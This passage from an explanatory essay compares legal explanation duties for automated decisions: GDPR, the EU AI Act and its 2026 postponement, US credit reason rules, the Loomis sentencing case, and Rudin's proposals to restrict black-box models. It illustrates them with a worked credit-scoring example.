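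An explanation therefore has to be accurate, but it can be incomplete. The bank would not meet this standard by sending Ben the 10,500 weights of its neural network. It might meet it with a counterfactual explanation, such as telling him that he would have got the loan without the missed payment. The points table should also qualify, since it is short and is the procedure actually applied. SHAP figures are harder to judge because they depend on a comparison with other applicants, and a court would have to decide whether they describe the procedure applied to Ben.

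### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires their makers to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation what role the system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires an interpretable model, and post-hoc explanations could probably supply much of the information they require.

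In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Article 13 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Omnibus did not amend the right to an explanation in Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 remains, so that right should already apply.

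Two other provisions make this doubtful. The Omnibus postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Under the Omnibus, the Act also covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. Read literally, that would exempt the bank's current neural network until someone redesigned it after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

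### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't say only that the applicant's score was too low. But the reasons can be brief. The official commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and that a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

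The commentary also describes two ways a lender using a scoring system can choose the reasons. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. The averages below are made up.

| Factor | Ben's points | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
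| High debt | 0 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| New job | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Savings | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Both methods rank the missed payment first, but the first method ranks the new job second and the other ranks Ben's lack of savings second. If the bank reported only two reasons, the second reason Ben saw would depend on which method it chose. With the points table, he could see all four lines.

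For an additive model like this one, the second method gives the same figures as SHAP does when SHAP compares Ben with all applicants. A bank that uses a neural network has to estimate the reasons with a post-hoc method.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said in Circular 2022-03 that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and warned that they might be unable to validate post-hoc explanations of less interpretable models. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the circular among the documents the bureau withdrew in May 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owed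 applicants specific reasons, but it removed the bureau's clearest warning about relying on post-hoc explanations to find them.

### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could consult COMPAS at sentencing even though its owner kept the calculation secret. A judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's high risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the scores without seeing how COMPAS worked.

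The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It said that judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the scores to come with a written warning about the secrecy and the concern that such tools may rate minority offenders as high-risk too often. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

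But Loomis couldn't learn from checking his form which entries mattered. Judges can take the warning as a reminder to be cautious, but they can't learn from it whether a particular score is too high.

A 2019 Idaho law opened to public inspection the documents and data used to build and validate tools that assess defendants before trial. It also gave defendants the right to review the calculations behind their own scores, and barred the tools' makers from using trade secrecy to block such requests in criminal cases. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring transparency, though it would not make a neural network easier to follow.

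| Rule | What it requires | Who receives it | Could a post-hoc explanation be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | the procedure and principles actually applied | person affected | yes, if accurate and intelligible |
| AI Act, Article 13 | information for interpreting the output | organisation using the system | probably |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | person affected | probably |
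| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | the principal reasons | refused applicant | yes, if it identifies the real reasons |
| *Loomis* | a warning about the score | sentencing judge | no explanation of the score required |
| Idaho's 2019 law | documents, data and individual calculations | public and defendants | no |

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin would go further than these laws. She proposes banning black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well or, as a weaker alternative, requiring disclosure of how well interpretable models do. She suggests treating the sale of a banned black box as a form of false advertising. In her statement to the US Senate's forum, she said the ban should at least cover bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would make exceptions for models that are 100% accurate and for results that people can easily check.

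Both proposals depend on a comparison that none of the laws above requires. A regulator would have to settle several questions before enforcing either.

The company knows the data best, but it has a reason to build a weak interpretable model. It could report a truthful figure for logistic regression on the raw columns, without the kind of carefully chosen thresholds that nearly closed the gap in the FICO data. This would make its black box look much more valuable than it is. The regulator could reduce this risk by listing several methods that every company has to try, or by inviting outsiders to compete, as FICO did.

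Outsiders can't build a model that can be compared fairly with a company's unless they have the records the company used to train its own. Those records may contain private information, and the company may have paid a lot for them. A public agency could keep a separate set of records for testing. Rudin points out that NIST, the US standards agency, already tests face recognition programs that anyone may submit, and proposes extending this to other high-stakes algorithms. An agency could measure a program's accuracy without publishing its code, but it would still need representative records with known outcomes.

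Suppose the regulator treats two models as equal if their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point. In a test like the earlier one, where the models disagree on 100 of 1,000 applicants, the margin of error is about two points. If the bank's network scores one point higher than the points table, its true accuracy could be anywhere from one point lower to three points higher than the table's. Neither the bank nor the regulator can then prove from the test whether the two models count as equal.

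The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. Rudin would put it on organisations, so the bank would have to use the table. If the regulator had to prove that the models were equal, the bank could keep the network, and companies would have a reason to keep test data scarce. With 10,000 applicants and the same rate of disagreement, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.6 points, which is narrow enough to settle many cases.

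The regulator would also have to choose the measure of accuracy in advance, or each company could pick the one on which its black box did best. It would need to limit complexity too, since decision trees are considered interpretable but a person can't follow one with a thousand leaves. The stricter rule would also need a deadline for switching, in case someone found an equally accurate points table a year after the bank had installed its network.

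The weaker proposal avoids some of these problems because the regulator doesn't have to declare two models equal. The regulator could publish both figures with their margins of error and let buyers or courts judge whether the difference justifies a black box. Rudin expects organisations to build the interpretable model carefully because they would otherwise risk criticism. That seems optimistic if critics can't get the data. Spot checks by the regulator would help and would cost less than building a rival to every black box.

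### Laws and guidance with similar ideas

France has come close to the stricter proposal for decisions by public authorities. In June 2018, its Constitutional Council ruled that an authority that decides by algorithm alone must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. Authorities may not rely solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without human control and validation. If secrecy prevents an authority from disclosing how an algorithm works, it can't let the algorithm decide alone. The ruling applies whether or not an interpretable model would be as accurate, and it does not bar black boxes that only advise an official.

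US employment law already uses the idea of an equally good alternative. Since 1991, an employer whose hiring test disadvantages one group can lose a discrimination case even if the test serves a business need. This happens if the people suing show that a less discriminatory method would serve the same need and that the employer refuses to adopt it. This shows that courts can work with a rule like Rudin's. But the people suing have to find the alternative themselves, which would be difficult for someone like Ben.

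The weaker proposal resembles guidance that US banking regulators issued in 2011. The guidance called comparison with alternative approaches a fundamental part of sound modelling, but it did not require banks to include an interpretable alternative or publish the results. Buyers could go further without a new law. For example, a court system could require every company that offers it a risk score to report how accurate a short points table is on the same records.

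### Trade secrets

Rudin accepts that a firm that charges for each prediction could lose most of its income if customers could use a free table instead. She also concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed its air-quality model if it had been required to reveal it, and that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from doing useful work.

Her answer is that a government or foundation could pay a lump sum for an interpretable model and then release it to everyone. This is practical for parole or bail, where the state is the main customer and already holds the records, but less practical for lending, where banks compete partly through better predictions and don't want to share them.

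Courts can also examine a secret without publishing it. In the Austrian case, the CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The court can order full or partial disclosure to the other side, and EU law allows it to restrict who sees the documents.

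This would let a judge check whether the bank had told Ben the truth. It would do little for other applicants, who would each have to bring their own case, or for researchers looking for errors Ben hadn't noticed. Wider access can reveal more. Rudin describes how a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of software that analysed mixtures of DNA. Concerns about its accuracy then emerged, and the software was eventually discontinued. The judge later cited estimates that it could be wrong more than half the time for samples from four or more people.

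### Gaming the model

Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that people who know a model's rules will manipulate them. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness well, anyone who raises their score also becomes a safer borrower, and publishing the rules benefits everyone.

Her reply works for only some lines of the points table. A borrower who pays off debts to get a better score does become less likely to default. But Carla, who had 3 points and later defaulted, could have borrowed three months' income from her sister for a week, shown the bank her balance, and had one point taken off. With 2 points she would have got the loan without being any less likely to default. The bank can prevent this by using her average savings over the past year, but it might not think of doing so until somebody has tried the trick, so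 publishing the table has a drawback at first.

Gaming is a poor reason to keep recidivism scores secret, because a prisoner can't change his age or the number of his past offences. It is also a weak reason for secrecy in lending if the bank already has to tell refused applicants what would have changed the result. Carla, for example, would learn that savings would have been enough. The objection is strongest for fraud detection, where people who learn the rules can change their behaviour to avoid being caught. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that detect financial fraud.
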